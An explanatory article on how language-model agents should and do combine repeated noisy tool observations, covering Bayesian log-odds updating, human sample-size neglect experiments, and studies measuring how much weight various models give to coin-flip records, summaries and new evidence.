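# How language model agents combine repeated tool observations into beliefs and decisions

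## What it takes to combine repeated observations correctly

A language model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, uses tools to work on a task. A tool may be a search engine, a set of software tests, a laboratory instrument or another model that writes reports. The model writes an action, such as a query or a command. The surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then writes its next action from this longer text. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the budget runs out, which can take hundreds of rounds on a long task.

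A tool observation is the result a tool returns to an agent, and many of these observations are noisy. A test score can shift with the random seed, an instrument can drift, and a search can return an outdated page. So an agent often has several observations of the same unknown thing, some of which disagree, and must combine them into one judgement.

An ordinary tracking program stores an estimate and revises it when data arrive, whereas a plain agent stores only the transcript. The model forms any belief, such as whether a drug works, while it processes that transcript to write the next piece of text. Researchers can measure the belief by asking the model to state a probability, by looking at the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words, such as "yes" and "no"), or by observing its choices. These methods can give different results.

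An agent may change its belief too much after one extreme result and too little after a run of consistent, unremarkable results. Judging whether a change is too large or too small requires a standard, and probability theory provides an exact one for simple cases.

### Evidence adds up in log-odds

Take two rival hypotheses, A and B. The odds of A are its probability divided by the probability of B. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable that observation is under A than under B. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies one by the other:

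odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio)

The last term is the log-odds update. With natural logarithms, log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, log-odds of 2 mean 88% and log-odds of 5 mean 99.3%. If the observations are independent once the true hypothesis is fixed, their updates simply add, in any order. (Observations that share a source of error need a discount.)

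People don't naturally add up evidence from separate signals. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of being real, and each of two independent signals is ten times more probable if it is real. One signal raises the probability to about 9%, and both together raise it to about 50%. Someone who averages two reports of "9%" stays at 9% and discards most of the evidence. Piccione and Rubinstein describe this mistake in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, where people do not see that two weak positive signals of a rare event are strong evidence when combined.

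### Four heads in four, or twelve in twenty

A spun coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but you don't know which side, and you start from even odds. Each head is 1.5 times as likely if the coin favours heads as it is if the coin favours tails, and the reverse is true for each tail.

Four heads in four spins give odds of 1.5 to the fourth power, about 5 to 1, which is a probability of 83.5% that the coin favours heads. Twelve heads in twenty spins give the same probability, because each tail cancels one head and only the difference between the two counts matters, which is four in both cases.

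Most people find this odd because a perfect run looks much more impressive than 60% heads. The two samples differ in strength and weight of evidence. Strength is how extreme the evidence is (100% heads against 60%), and weight is how much of it there is, counted in independent observations (4 against 20). Some authors instead use "weight of evidence" for the log-odds update. If strength is measured as the share of heads minus the share of tails, the correct log-odds in the coin problem are proportional to strength times weight, which is 4 for both samples (1 × 4 and 0.2 × 20). Sample-size neglect means giving evidence nearly the same influence whether it rests on few observations or many.

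The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky asked students about this coin in a study published in 1992. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) includes an early manuscript of the study, in which the participants were 16 Stanford students. Each student saw twelve imaginary samples of 3 to 33 spins, always with more heads than tails, and for each stated a probability that the coin favoured heads. The student whose answers were closest to correct would win $20. The table gives the median answers. Bayes' rule requires every number in a row to be the same.

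| Heads minus tails | Correct answer | 3 spins | 5 spins | 9 spins | 17 spins | 33 spins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 63% | 60% | 55% | 54.5% | |
| 3 | 77% | 85% | 80% | 66.9% | 59.5% | |
| 5 | 88% | | 92.5% | 77% | 64.5% | 60% |

Five heads in five spins produced more confidence than the evidence justified, while 19 heads in 33 spins, which is equally good evidence, produced hardly any. The manuscript reports regression coefficients of 1.0 for the logarithm of strength and 0.17 for the logarithm of weight, whereas Bayes' rule gives both the same coefficient. Doubling the number of spins at the same share of heads should double the log-odds, but a coefficient of 0.17 means that it raises them by only about an eighth.

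Sixteen students is a very small sample. The published version had 35, according to *A Model of Non-Belief in the Law of Large Numbers* (Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond, 2013), and kept the commonly quoted medians, 92.5% versus 64.5%. A more serious objection is that the coin was imaginary and a prize for the closest answer does not reward people for stating what they really believe.

Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations*, repeated the experiment to address those complaints. They recruited 111 people at the University of Durham and rolled real ten-sided dice from one of two cups. The dice in one cup had six white and four blue sides, and those in the other had the reverse. Participants bet real money at 19 different odds on which cup had been used, and a separate set of lottery choices let the experimenters correct for risk aversion.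 Samples with equal evidence should have produced equal beliefs. Small, extreme samples still moved people further, but the average gap was 6.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 in the original. Without the correction for risk, it would have been 12.3. On average, people moved too little after every kind of sample, and they fell further short when the sample was large. People therefore still neglected sample size under a stricter test, but the measured size of the effect depends heavily on how the experimenter infers their beliefs.

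### One reading of 95 against nine of 70

Every head in a series of coin flips is equally strong evidence, but tools more often return numbers, and a single number can be extreme.

Suppose an agent measures a quantity whose true value is either 70 or 80, each equally probable at the start. The tool's readings scatter around the truth in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The logarithm of a bell curve falls with the squared distance from its centre, divided by twice the variance, which is 50 here. For a reading x, the update in favour of 80 is therefore

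((x − 70)² − (x − 80)²) / 50 = 0.4 × (x − 75)

A reading of 95 adds 8 to the log-odds that the true value is 80 rather than 70. On its own, it gives odds of about 3,000 to 1 in favor of 80. Each reading of exactly 70 subtracts 2, so four of them cancel the 95 and a fifth makes 70 more likely. With nine readings of 70 and one of 95, the log-odds are −10, or about 22,000 to 1 in favor of 70. The order of the readings doesn't matter.

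The reading of 95 is suspicious, though, because it lies five standard deviations above 70 and three above 80, and a working tool would almost never return a value that far from either. The calculation should therefore include the chance that the tool failed. Suppose the tool malfunctions 5% of the time and, when it does, returns any value from 0 to 200 with equal probability.

A reading near 95 can now come from either a working tool or a malfunction. The malfunction contributes a probability density of 0.00025 whether the truth is 80 or 70. The working tool contributes about 0.00084 if the truth is 80 and almost nothing if it is 70. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 4.4, and the update is only about 1.5 in natural-log units, which is less than the update from a single reading of 70.

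| Reading | Update for 80, tool never malfunctions | Update for 80, tool malfunctions 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 80 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| 85 | +4.0 | +3.7 |
| 90 | +6.0 | +3.6 |
| 95 | +8.0 | +1.5 |
| 100 | +10.0 | +0.1 |

The right-hand column rises to a peak at a reading of about 87 or 88, then falls sharply. Beyond that point, a more extreme reading is evidence about the tool and hardly any about the quantity. Ordinary readings near 70 or 80 keep almost all their weight as evidence. The correct response to an outlier therefore depends on how the tool fails, which an agent seldom knows exactly. The agent can still reduce that uncertainty with a re-test, which means measuring the same thing again.

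### When one result should dominate

The correct conclusion depends on the sum of the updates from all the results, so a single result with a large enough update can outweigh the majority.

One reason is that instruments differ in precision. Suppose the agent also has an instrument that never malfunctions and has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 5. A single reading of 79 from it adds 40 to the log-odds for 80, enough to outweigh nineteen readings of 70 from the noisy tool. An agent that favored 70 because of those nineteen readings would be counting results without weighting them by precision. Reliability matters as much as precision. If the precise instrument malfunctions 5% of the time, in the same way as before, the same reading of 79 adds only about 6.8, because a malfunction could have produced it whatever the true value. Four readings of 70 from the noisy tool would then outweigh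 it.

The other reason is that some observations are decisive. A single valid input that crashes a program refutes the claim that it handles every valid input, however many tests it passed before. Similarly, suppose an agent looks for a file with a search tool that finds an existing file 60% of the time and never reports one that doesn't exist. Nine empty searches cut the odds that the file exists by a factor of about 3,800, but one later hit still proves that it exists, because a hit is impossible if there is no file.

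### A belief should not drift in a direction its holder can foresee

The checks so far require someone to know the likelihoods and compute the correct answer, but another check does not. A rational agent expects its next observation to leave its belief unchanged on average. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it would already have reason to be more confident today. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale.

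After one head, the probability that the coin favours heads is 60%. The chance that the next spin lands heads is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. A head would raise the belief to 69.2%, and a tail would return it to 50%. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their chances of 52% and 48%, is 60%, the same as the current belief. This holds for any claim A. The probability of A after each possible observation, times the probability of that observation, is the probability of both together, and these products sum to the current probability of A. The result holds however the agent picks its next test.

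Only the average change in belief has to be zero. Someone who is 99% sure of something may well expect to become slightly surer, as long as a small chance of a large drop in confidence balances it.

An outsider can catch errors without knowing the correct probabilities by recording an agent's belief after every observation, over many tasks. If the belief tends to jump after a striking result and then slide back, the agent overreacts. If it tends to keep moving in the same direction, the agent underreacts. A single run isn't enough, because a belief can slide back by chance, and the mix of tasks has to match what the agent had reason to expect at the outset. The test also can't catch an agent that never changes its belief.

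### How people do it

People sometimes change their beliefs too little in response to evidence and sometimes too much, and for a long time these findings looked contradictory. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and others found that people who saw long series of draws adjusted their beliefs too little, a pattern they named conservatism. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman then found researchers drawing bold conclusions from tiny samples. Griffin and Tversky (2002), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, a reprint of the coin study, list doctors, engineers and security analysts among the overconfident, but not weather forecasters, who find out quickly whether they were right. In the original study they proposed that people attend to the strength of evidence at the expense of its weight, which fits both findings. Such people would underreact to large samples of moderate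 strength, which Edwards used, and overreact to small samples with striking results, which Tversky and Kahneman studied.

The bias looks milder in the pooled studies than in the coin experiment, but it is still large. Benjamin and colleagues collected 99 data points from nine papers in which people judged which of two equally probable sources had produced a sample. Their regression has the same form as the coin study's, with 1 as the correct value for each coefficient. The coefficient for the sample proportion was 0.91, which is close to correct. The coefficient for sample size was 0.49 overall and about 0.68 in the three papers that paid people for accuracy. Overall, people inferred too little from the samples, and the few cases of overreaction came from small samples with hypotheses that were close together.

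In a further experiment in the 1990 manuscript, 50 students saw nine heads in twelve spins. When the coin had either a 60% or a 50% chance of heads, the correct probability that it was the 60% coin was 72%, and the median answer was 75%. When the alternative to the 60% coin was one with a 25% chance of heads, the correct probability rose to 99.8%, but the median answer rose only to 80%. The students looked at how well the data fitted one hypothesis and paid little attention to how badly they fitted the other. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, proposed a more general hypothesis that people know which way to revise their beliefs but not by how much, so they revise too much on weak signals and too little on strong ones. They tested it in four settings, including abstract experiments and sports betting markets.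 *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* attributes the pattern to limited attention. In this account, people learn from experience how informative signals usually are, and adjust that estimate only partly to the case before them.

Results that carry no information can also distort people's beliefs. In an experiment by the economist David Grether, which Benjamin and colleagues re-examined, the first four draws all pointed to the same source, and the median belief in that source was 95%. The next four draws split two and two, which should have changed nothing, but the median fell to 70%. This would be expected if people pool all the draws and look at the overall proportion, which was now six out of eight. Other experiments compared showing samples in pieces with showing them whole, but their results conflict, so it is unclear whether people do better when results arrive one at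 a time.

People also underestimate how close the observed proportion in a large sample is likely to be to the true rate. Benjamin and colleagues call this non-belief in the law of large numbers. Kahneman and Tversky asked people how likely it was that between 45% and 55% of a fair coin's flips would be heads. The median answer was about one in five, whether the coin was flipped 10, 100 or 1,000 times. That is close to the true probability for 10 flips, about one in four, but for 1,000 flips the outcome is almost certain.

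Benjamin and colleagues build on this with a model in which a person reasons as if every sample had its own rate, scattered around the true one. More data then reduce uncertainty only about that sample's rate, so the person keeps some doubt about the true rate no matter how much evidence they see. That doubt can let a vivid anecdote have too much influence. Someone who has read a summary of thousands of car owners' experiences should barely react to one stranger's story about a breakdown, even if they give that story a hundred times its proper weight. But if they never drew a firm conclusion from the summary, the story can still change their mind.

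## Coin flips and whether a model keeps track of how many it has seen

Flipping a coin of unknown bias is about the simplest way to test whether a language model combines repeated observations correctly. Every flip is equally reliable, a short formula gives the right answer after any sequence, and a hundred flips fit in a prompt. The model needs no tools, so any error comes from how it handles the observations.

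### The case that models are roughly Bayesian

Models adjust to examples in their prompt without retraining, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested whether this adjustment follows Bayes' rule. They gave open models unfinished sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and read each model's belief from the probabilities it assigned to "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Most of the models had no more than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size).

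Every model favoured heads before it had seen any flips. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt didn't help much. Models without instruction tuning (extra training in following requests) gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever the stated bias. Showing the models flips helped more. Three flips improved their predictions significantly and longer sequences improved them further, although some error remained even after 100 flips. Gupta and colleagues concluded that models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of the error comes from a poor starting point.

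If that is right, the fault is mild, because a bad prior matters less as evidence accumulates. A prior worth ten flips makes up half of the belief after ten real flips and a tenth of it after ninety.

But another of their experiments points to a more serious problem. They used a sequence of 100 flips in which the chance of heads was 75% for the first 50 and 25% for the rest. Ordinary Bayesian updating did not explain the models' predictions. A version that gradually forgets fitted better, in some cases almost perfectly. It keeps a running count of heads and a running count of tails, and shrinks both before adding each new flip:

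new count = γ × old count + (1 if the flip landed on that side, otherwise 0)

The predicted chance of heads is the heads count divided by the sum of the heads and tails counts. A discount factor γ of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating. With a smaller γ, the latest flip counts as 1, the flip before it as γ, the one before that as γ², and so on. The sum of these numbers is the weight of evidence behind the belief, and it never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), however long the sequence gets. The right-hand column of the table shows this limit, calculated from the discount factors that Gupta and colleagues fitted.

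| Model | Fitted discount factor | Most flips a belief can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |

Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight, but this is hard to reconcile with the lower half of the table. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the latest flip makes up about half of the prediction, whether 10 or 100 flips came before it. This weighting may be reasonable, because the coin did change halfway through and anyone who suspects that a coin may change should favour recent flips. We can't tell from the experiment whether the model was sensibly allowing for a change or failing to accumulate evidence.

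### What the martingale tests add

A model that follows the forgetting rule also satisfies the martingale property, one test of rationality, under its own forecasts. Suppose the discounted counts add up to N and the model predicts heads with probability p. If that prediction is right, the heads count after the next flip will average γNp + p and the total will be γN + 1, so the new prediction will average p. But the model fails another test of rationality, because its answers depend on the order of the flips, which would not be true of a Bayesian who believed the coin's bias was fixed. When the flips come from a real coin with a fixed bias, the model's belief keeps jumping towards the latest result and sliding back, which an outside observer would recognise as overreaction.

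In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), Falck, Wang and Holmes applied the martingale approach to in-context learning. Their work also involves exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the observations carries no information. Gupta and colleagues set that assumption aside to study the basic update, so the two groups judged models by different standards.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the test more recently in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. Five models chose batches of experiments from chemical and biological datasets, and a separate model extracted the beliefs expressed in their reasoning. The researchers found that noise in these belief readings can make the usual form of the test show overreaction even when the underlying beliefs are rational, because a reading that happens to be too high is usually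 followed by a lower one. After correcting for this noise, they still found that all five models overreacted to new data, most of all after the first batch.

The order of evidence also matters in verbal settings. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) finds that models approximate Bayesian updating well by default. But when weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of a conviction fell sharply. Models kept departing from the Bayesian pattern even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule.

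### A hundred flips, one per turn

An agent usually gets its observations over many turns, with its own replies in between. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this setup with coin flips, using seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model saw 100 flips, one per turn, from a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. After each partial sequence, the researchers asked a multiple-choice question about the next flip and took the probability of the "heads" option as the model's running estimate. They swapped the order of the options and combined the results so that a preference for the first option would cancel out.

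The estimates mostly moved in the right direction, and those for the three coins diverged as flips accumulated, more clearly in larger models. But small models tended to stay too close to 50%, while large ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100% when the evidence supported a much more moderate estimate. The smaller models also gave visibly different estimates when the same flips arrived together in a single prompt, so part of their error came from the format of the conversation.

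The large models' overshooting could come from overconfidence about the coin or from the wording of the prompt, "Predict the next flip". Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 75% of the time, and who wants to be right as often as possible, should answer heads every time. A model that puts nearly all its probability on "heads" may be doing the same while having a sensible estimate of the bias. Next-word probabilities alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

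### Why the right prediction doesn't show that the model used the count

Even a model that predicted perfectly after every flip would leave a question open. If you start with no idea of a coin's bias, so that every value is equally likely, and you then see k heads in n tosses, the correct probability that the next toss lands heads is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses gives a prediction of 2/4, and twenty heads in forty give 21/42. Both are 50%, but the second is based on twenty times as much evidence, and the difference shows only after new tosses. One more head raises the first prediction to 60% and the second to 51.2%. If sixteen more tosses bring twelve heads instead, the first rises to 70% and the second to only about 57%.

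Two agents can report the same estimate and then disagree after seeing the same new tosses. A benchmark that checks only the first estimate will score them equally. To find out whether a model kept track of how many tosses it saw, the experimenter has to show it more tosses and measure how much its estimate changes.

### Measuring a belief in observations

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built the experiment in *Same Answer, Different Future* around this idea. They tested nine open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), ranging from 8 to 397 billion parameters. The prompt states that the coin has an unknown but fixed probability of heads and that the tosses are independent, so the possibility of a changing coin can't justify forgetting earlier tosses.

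1. The prompt presents old evidence in one of two forms. A record writes out every toss in order. A summary gives only the counts, for example 48 heads and 16 tails in 64 observations.
2. The model answers a question about the coin without reasoning first. One version asks for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, and another asks for the probability that the next toss is heads.
3. The researchers append the same sixteen new tosses to both forms of evidence. Either 4 or 12 of the new tosses are heads.
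4. They ask again and measure how far the answer has moved.

A record and its summary contain the same evidence about the coin, so someone reasoning correctly would give the same answer to both at every stage.

To turn the movement into a weight, Li and colleagues fit a straight line to the answers from many such prompts:

answer = c + a × (share of heads in the old tosses) + S × (share of heads in the new tosses)

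Here c is a constant, a measures how much of the old evidence survives in the answer, and S measures how strongly the answer follows the new tosses. With m new tosses, the weight of the old belief is

w = m × a / S

If someone applies the formula above to n old tosses and m new ones, a is n/(n + m + 2) and S is m/(n + m + 2). The common denominator cancels, so w equals n. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 0.78, S is 0.195 and w is 64. If a is 0.5 and S is 0.38, which are typical values for the largest models in the study, w is about 21, so the model gives the 64 old tosses the weight of 21.

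Some models squeeze all their answers towards 50%, which shrinks a and S by the same factor. Because w is a ratio, this leaves it unchanged. The measure therefore penalises a model for weighing old evidence wrongly against new, but not for keeping its estimates too close to 50%.

### What 64 observations are worth

Li and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on a fitted line. They chose records and summaries of 64 tosses that gave a model next-toss estimates within two percentage points of each other. They then measured the gap between the model's estimate after 12 heads in 16 new tosses and its estimate after 4 heads. The correct gap is 9.8 points. Qwen3-32B came very close, with gaps of 9.6 points for the record and 10.1 for the summary. Gemma-3-27B moved too far in both cases, with gaps of 15.3 points for the record and 23.8 for the summary. Unlike Gemma, Qwen3.8-27B moved less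 with the summary than with the record, with gaps of 4.4 and 11.0 points. In five of the six models compared, a record and a summary that had produced nearly the same estimate produced different ones after the same new tosses.

The table gives the weights for all nine models. Every entry should be 64.

| Model | Record, expected heads in 100 | Summary, expected heads in 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
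|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | no usable answers | no usable answers | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Every model gave the old tosses in the records too little influence and the new ones too much, treating a record of 64 tosses as if it held only 20 to 53. When the record counts as only 20, sixteen new tosses make up 44% of the combined evidence instead of the correct 20%. This would worry someone running an agent, because the latest batch of results too easily overrides a long, consistent history.

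Summaries are less predictable. Their weights run from 9 to 151, so some models nearly discard a summary and others cling to it.

Larger models did no better overall. On average, the weights were off by a factor of 2.1 in the six models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest. The largest models did somewhat better in one respect, giving a record and its summary nearly the same weight under the next-toss question, but that weight was between 21 and 32.

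The failure looks most like sample-size neglect when the number of tosses in the summary changes. Going from 8 tosses to 64 should multiply the weight by eight. Under the next-toss question, the weight in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 24 to 19, so the larger sample counted as slightly weaker evidence. The weight rose from 6 to 11 in Qwen3-8B and from 8 to 13 in Gemma-3-12B. These models' answers depended mostly on the proportion of heads and little on the number of tosses. Griffin and Tversky found a similar pattern in people with their imaginary coin. In the models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, the weight did increase with the number of tosses, but not always by the right amount. Under the expected-heads question, it grew fivefold in Qwen3-32B and fifteenfold in Qwen3.8-27B.

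### The same tosses on a different line

The layout of the text also changes how much the evidence counts. Li and colleagues usually put the new tosses on a separate line with a short heading. In another version, they continued the old record on the same line and instead measured belief by the probability the model gave to heads as the next token. After 64 old tosses, this probability should change with the share of heads in 16 new ones with a slope of 0.20.

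| Model | New tosses on a new line | New tosses on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.76 | 0.18 |

The tosses had about two to four times the influence they should have had when they were on a new line, but two of the three models almost ignored them when they were on the same line. A line break doesn't change the strength of the evidence. Tool results typically reach an agent as separate, labeled blocks of text, which is closer to the new-line format that produced the overreaction.

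The models' estimates also moved about twice as far when the new evidence was stated as a count ("twelve heads in sixteen further tosses") as when the same sixteen tosses were written out. An agent may therefore react differently to a tool that returns the average of sixteen runs than to one that returns all sixteen results, even though both give the same information about the average.

### How the question changes the belief

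For a coin with a fixed bias, the expected number of heads in 100 tosses equals the percentage chance of heads on the next toss, so a model with a single belief about the coin would give the same answer to both questions. In the table above, however, Qwen3-32B gives a summary of 64 tosses a weight of 128 under one question and 42 under the other.

The contrast is larger when the prompt only reports a rate, with no tosses to support it. When asked for the expected number of heads, Llama-3.1-8B repeated the reported rate, even after sixteen contrary tosses. When asked about the next toss, it gave the same report the weight of 54 observations. In Qwen3-8B, the same change of question reduced the weight of such a report from 288 observations to 10.

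Stated answers can also diverge from next-token predictions. After a record of 64 tosses, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next token followed the share of heads with a slope of 0.74, where 1 means following it fully. Its stated expected number of heads followed the same record with a slope of 0.02. The record shaped how the model continued the sequence and had almost no effect on what it said about the coin. (The weight of 25 for that cell of the table therefore means very little.)

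An average weight can also hide mixed behaviour. Under the expected-heads question, 74% of Qwen3-235B's answers after the new tosses repeated the old proportion, and the rest used the new evidence in various ways. The model's weight of 100 for the summary makes it appear consistently slow to update. An agent built on such a model would sometimes ignore a new result completely, rather than adjust a little each time.

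### A belief that the model reconstructs from the text

Li and colleagues propose that these models store an answer without storing how much evidence supports it. Each time a question arrives, the model estimates the answer again from whatever text it attends to. The form and position of the text matter because they change what information the model gets from it each time.

They tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B by hiding the first 48 of 64 tosses from everything that came after the record. The model had processed the later tosses with the earlier ones visible, so if it kept a running count, the later positions could have stored that count. But the weight fell from 14 observations to 4, and the belief's dependence on the old share of heads fell by about the same proportion.

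A second test used activation steering, which adds numbers to a model's internal activity. The researchers took the difference in activity between records with many heads and records with few, and added it once. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B this produced the right prediction, but sixteen new tosses then removed at least three quarters of the effect, compared with a little over half for ordinary records. A neutral passage of the same length, about a town library, left the artificial belief in place, so the loss came from the new evidence and not the extra text.

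The account fits those two models well, but Qwen3.8-27B kept the artificial belief about as firmly as a natural one. Before testing the three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, the researchers wrote down seven predictions, and 8 of the 14 cases they could evaluate came out as predicted. They mostly predicted correctly that the question and the form of the evidence would change the weight, but they were mostly wrong about how it would change. It is therefore reasonable to hypothesize that some models keep no count, though the measured weights do not depend on that hypothesis.

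### What happens when the model writes the counts down

Most of the problem disappears if the model reasons in text before it answers. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B both ways. When the models answered directly, they gave a record of 64 tosses a weight of 17 to 30 and a summary of the same tosses a weight of 16 to 107. When they reasoned first, they gave both forms a weight of 58 to 67, and they gave evidence from 16 tosses a weight of 15 or 16.

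The reasoning texts show why. In 94% to 99% of them, the model wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and computed a proportion from the total, so a number such as 64 entered the calculation at its full value.

The method depends on counting correctly, which the models often failed to do. They reached the right final answer 94% to 99% of the time when given a summary, but only 64% to 79% of the time when they had to count from a record themselves. Their answers followed the count they wrote down, even when it was wrong. In one example, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that contained 27 and answered 41% instead of the correct 42%. Qwen3.8-27B's answer matched its miscount in 179 of the 183 cases where the miscount would change the result. The models also used a median of roughly 1,900 to 11,100 tokens to process a record, more than twice as many as for its summary.

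Small miscounts like these do far less harm than treating 64 tosses as 20. An agent could avoid even these by having a program do the counting.

Reasoning helps less when the evidence doesn't include the number of trials. Given a reported rate and a statement of how often the source had been accurate, the three models chose different methods. Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the report and used only the new tosses. Qwen3-32B most often considered whether the source was right, and Qwen3.5-122B most often combined the report with the tosses according to the source's stated accuracy. Many tool results, such as a web page that gives a success rate but not the number of trials, also give the model no count to copy down.

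### The commercial models

Three newer commercial models did much better than the open ones. Li and colleagues could read only the commercial models' replies, so they asked each of these models for a whole number with no explanation.

| Model | Record of 64 | Summary of 64 | Reasoning during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 67 to 72 | 39 to 49 | Switched off |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 58 to 59 | 59 to 64 | Switched off, but still present on 5% of prompts |
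| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 66 | Lowest setting, present on 98% of prompts |

Each range covers the two questions. GPT-6 Sol gave a record nearly the right weight but undervalued the summary by a quarter to two fifths. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 were close to correct on both. So the finding that size doesn't help applies to the open models up to 397 billion parameters, not to every current system.

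Why these models do better is unclear. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a median of 156 reasoning tokens before answering, which may have been enough to add up the counts. Gemini 4 Argon mostly answered without visible reasoning, and we can't tell from its replies what it computed first. The prompts also differed. The open models in the main test continued a reply that the researchers had started, whereas the commercial models answered an ordinary question. When Li and colleagues tested two of the open models in the ordinary format, the weights changed again. Under the next-toss question, Qwen3-235B now gave a summary 2.7 times as much weight as its record, although the two had been nearly equal before. The format could explain part of any difference between the commercial and open models, but switching to an ordinary question doesn't fix the problem by itself.

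### What this means for an agent's memory

Long tasks produce more text than a model can conveniently keep, so many agents replace old parts of the transcript with a summary. The usual check is whether the summary preserves the facts and leads to the same answers. The coin results suggest also checking whether the agent reacts to new evidence as it would with the full transcript.

Suppose an agent has run an unreliable software test 64 times, with 48 passes, and its memory records this in one line. It runs the test 16 more times and gets only 4 passes, though the software has not changed. Pooling all 80 runs gives a pass rate of 65%. An agent that treated the summary as worth 9 runs would estimate about 43%, and one that treated it as worth 151 runs would estimate about 70%. Nine and 151 are the lowest and highest weights for a summary of 64 in the table of nine models above. Since a summary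 can get too little weight or too much, no single correction factor would fix the error.

A summary that says only "the test usually passes" would be even worse, since it removes the number that the agent could have used in its reasoning. Stating the count is a good start, but the agent also has to calculate with it, because a count in the text can have almost no effect on a smaller model's direct answer. The same is true of any written aid, including the running ledger that experimenters give to some assay agents.

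Li and colleagues didn't test working memory systems, retrieval from an external store or observations of unequal reliability. Each of their summaries was a single clean sentence placed directly before the question. Two numbers capture everything relevant about the coin tosses, so the experiment shows that a model can misjudge the amount of evidence even when the summary loses nothing. With real tool results, a summary may add to this problem by dropping the dates, the settings or the one failed calibration that explains an odd reading.

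### Textbook questions about sample size

A model can know that large samples are more reliable and still fail to act on it. In the best-known question on the subject, one hospital has about 45 births a day and another has about 15, and people have to say which one has more days in a year when over 60% of the babies are boys. The answer is the smaller one, because small samples stray further from the average. Most people say the two would be about the same.

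In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked language models three classic questions about sample-size neglect, 100 times each. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all three correctly every time. GPT-4 got two right every time and made the typical human mistake on the third every time. Llama 3 70B always failed one of the questions GPT-4 got right, and answered the other two correctly 88% and 100% of the time.

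Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones would probably do at least as well. But a model with a general grasp of sample size should not get one version of a question right 100 times and another wrong 100 times. The questions come from decades-old papers, so the training data may well have included them and their answers. A correct answer to the hospital question is therefore weak evidence that a model will give 64 measurements more weight than 8.

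In a behavioural study, *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) described a fictitious experiment to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B in which people had accepted or refused a series of bets on a fair coin. In one version the people were loss averse, meaning they gave losses more importance than equal gains. In another they gave gains more importance. The description gave the number of participants as either 43 or 10,583. The models then had to say which of these bets they would accept themselves.

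Both models copied the people in the description, and the number of people made no significant difference. A loss-aversion score of 1 means losses and gains count equally. After reading about loss-averse people, GPT-4o scored 1.26 with a large sample and 1.22 with a small one, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.74 with both. After reading about people with the opposite tendency, GPT-4o scored 1.07 with both sample sizes, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.94 with the large sample and 0.93 with the small one.

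The reported behaviour influenced the models' answers, but the sample size hardly did, even though the prompt called the experiment "very large" or "very small". This looks like sample-size neglect, but the task has no correct answer to measure it against. A rational reader could ignore both the sample of 43 people and the sample of 10,583, because other people's taste for gambling doesn't determine what the model should prefer.

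### Weak and strong signals

All the coin experiments above vary the number of observations while keeping each one equally informative. Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Experiments that vary how informative a single observation is could test whether models do the same.

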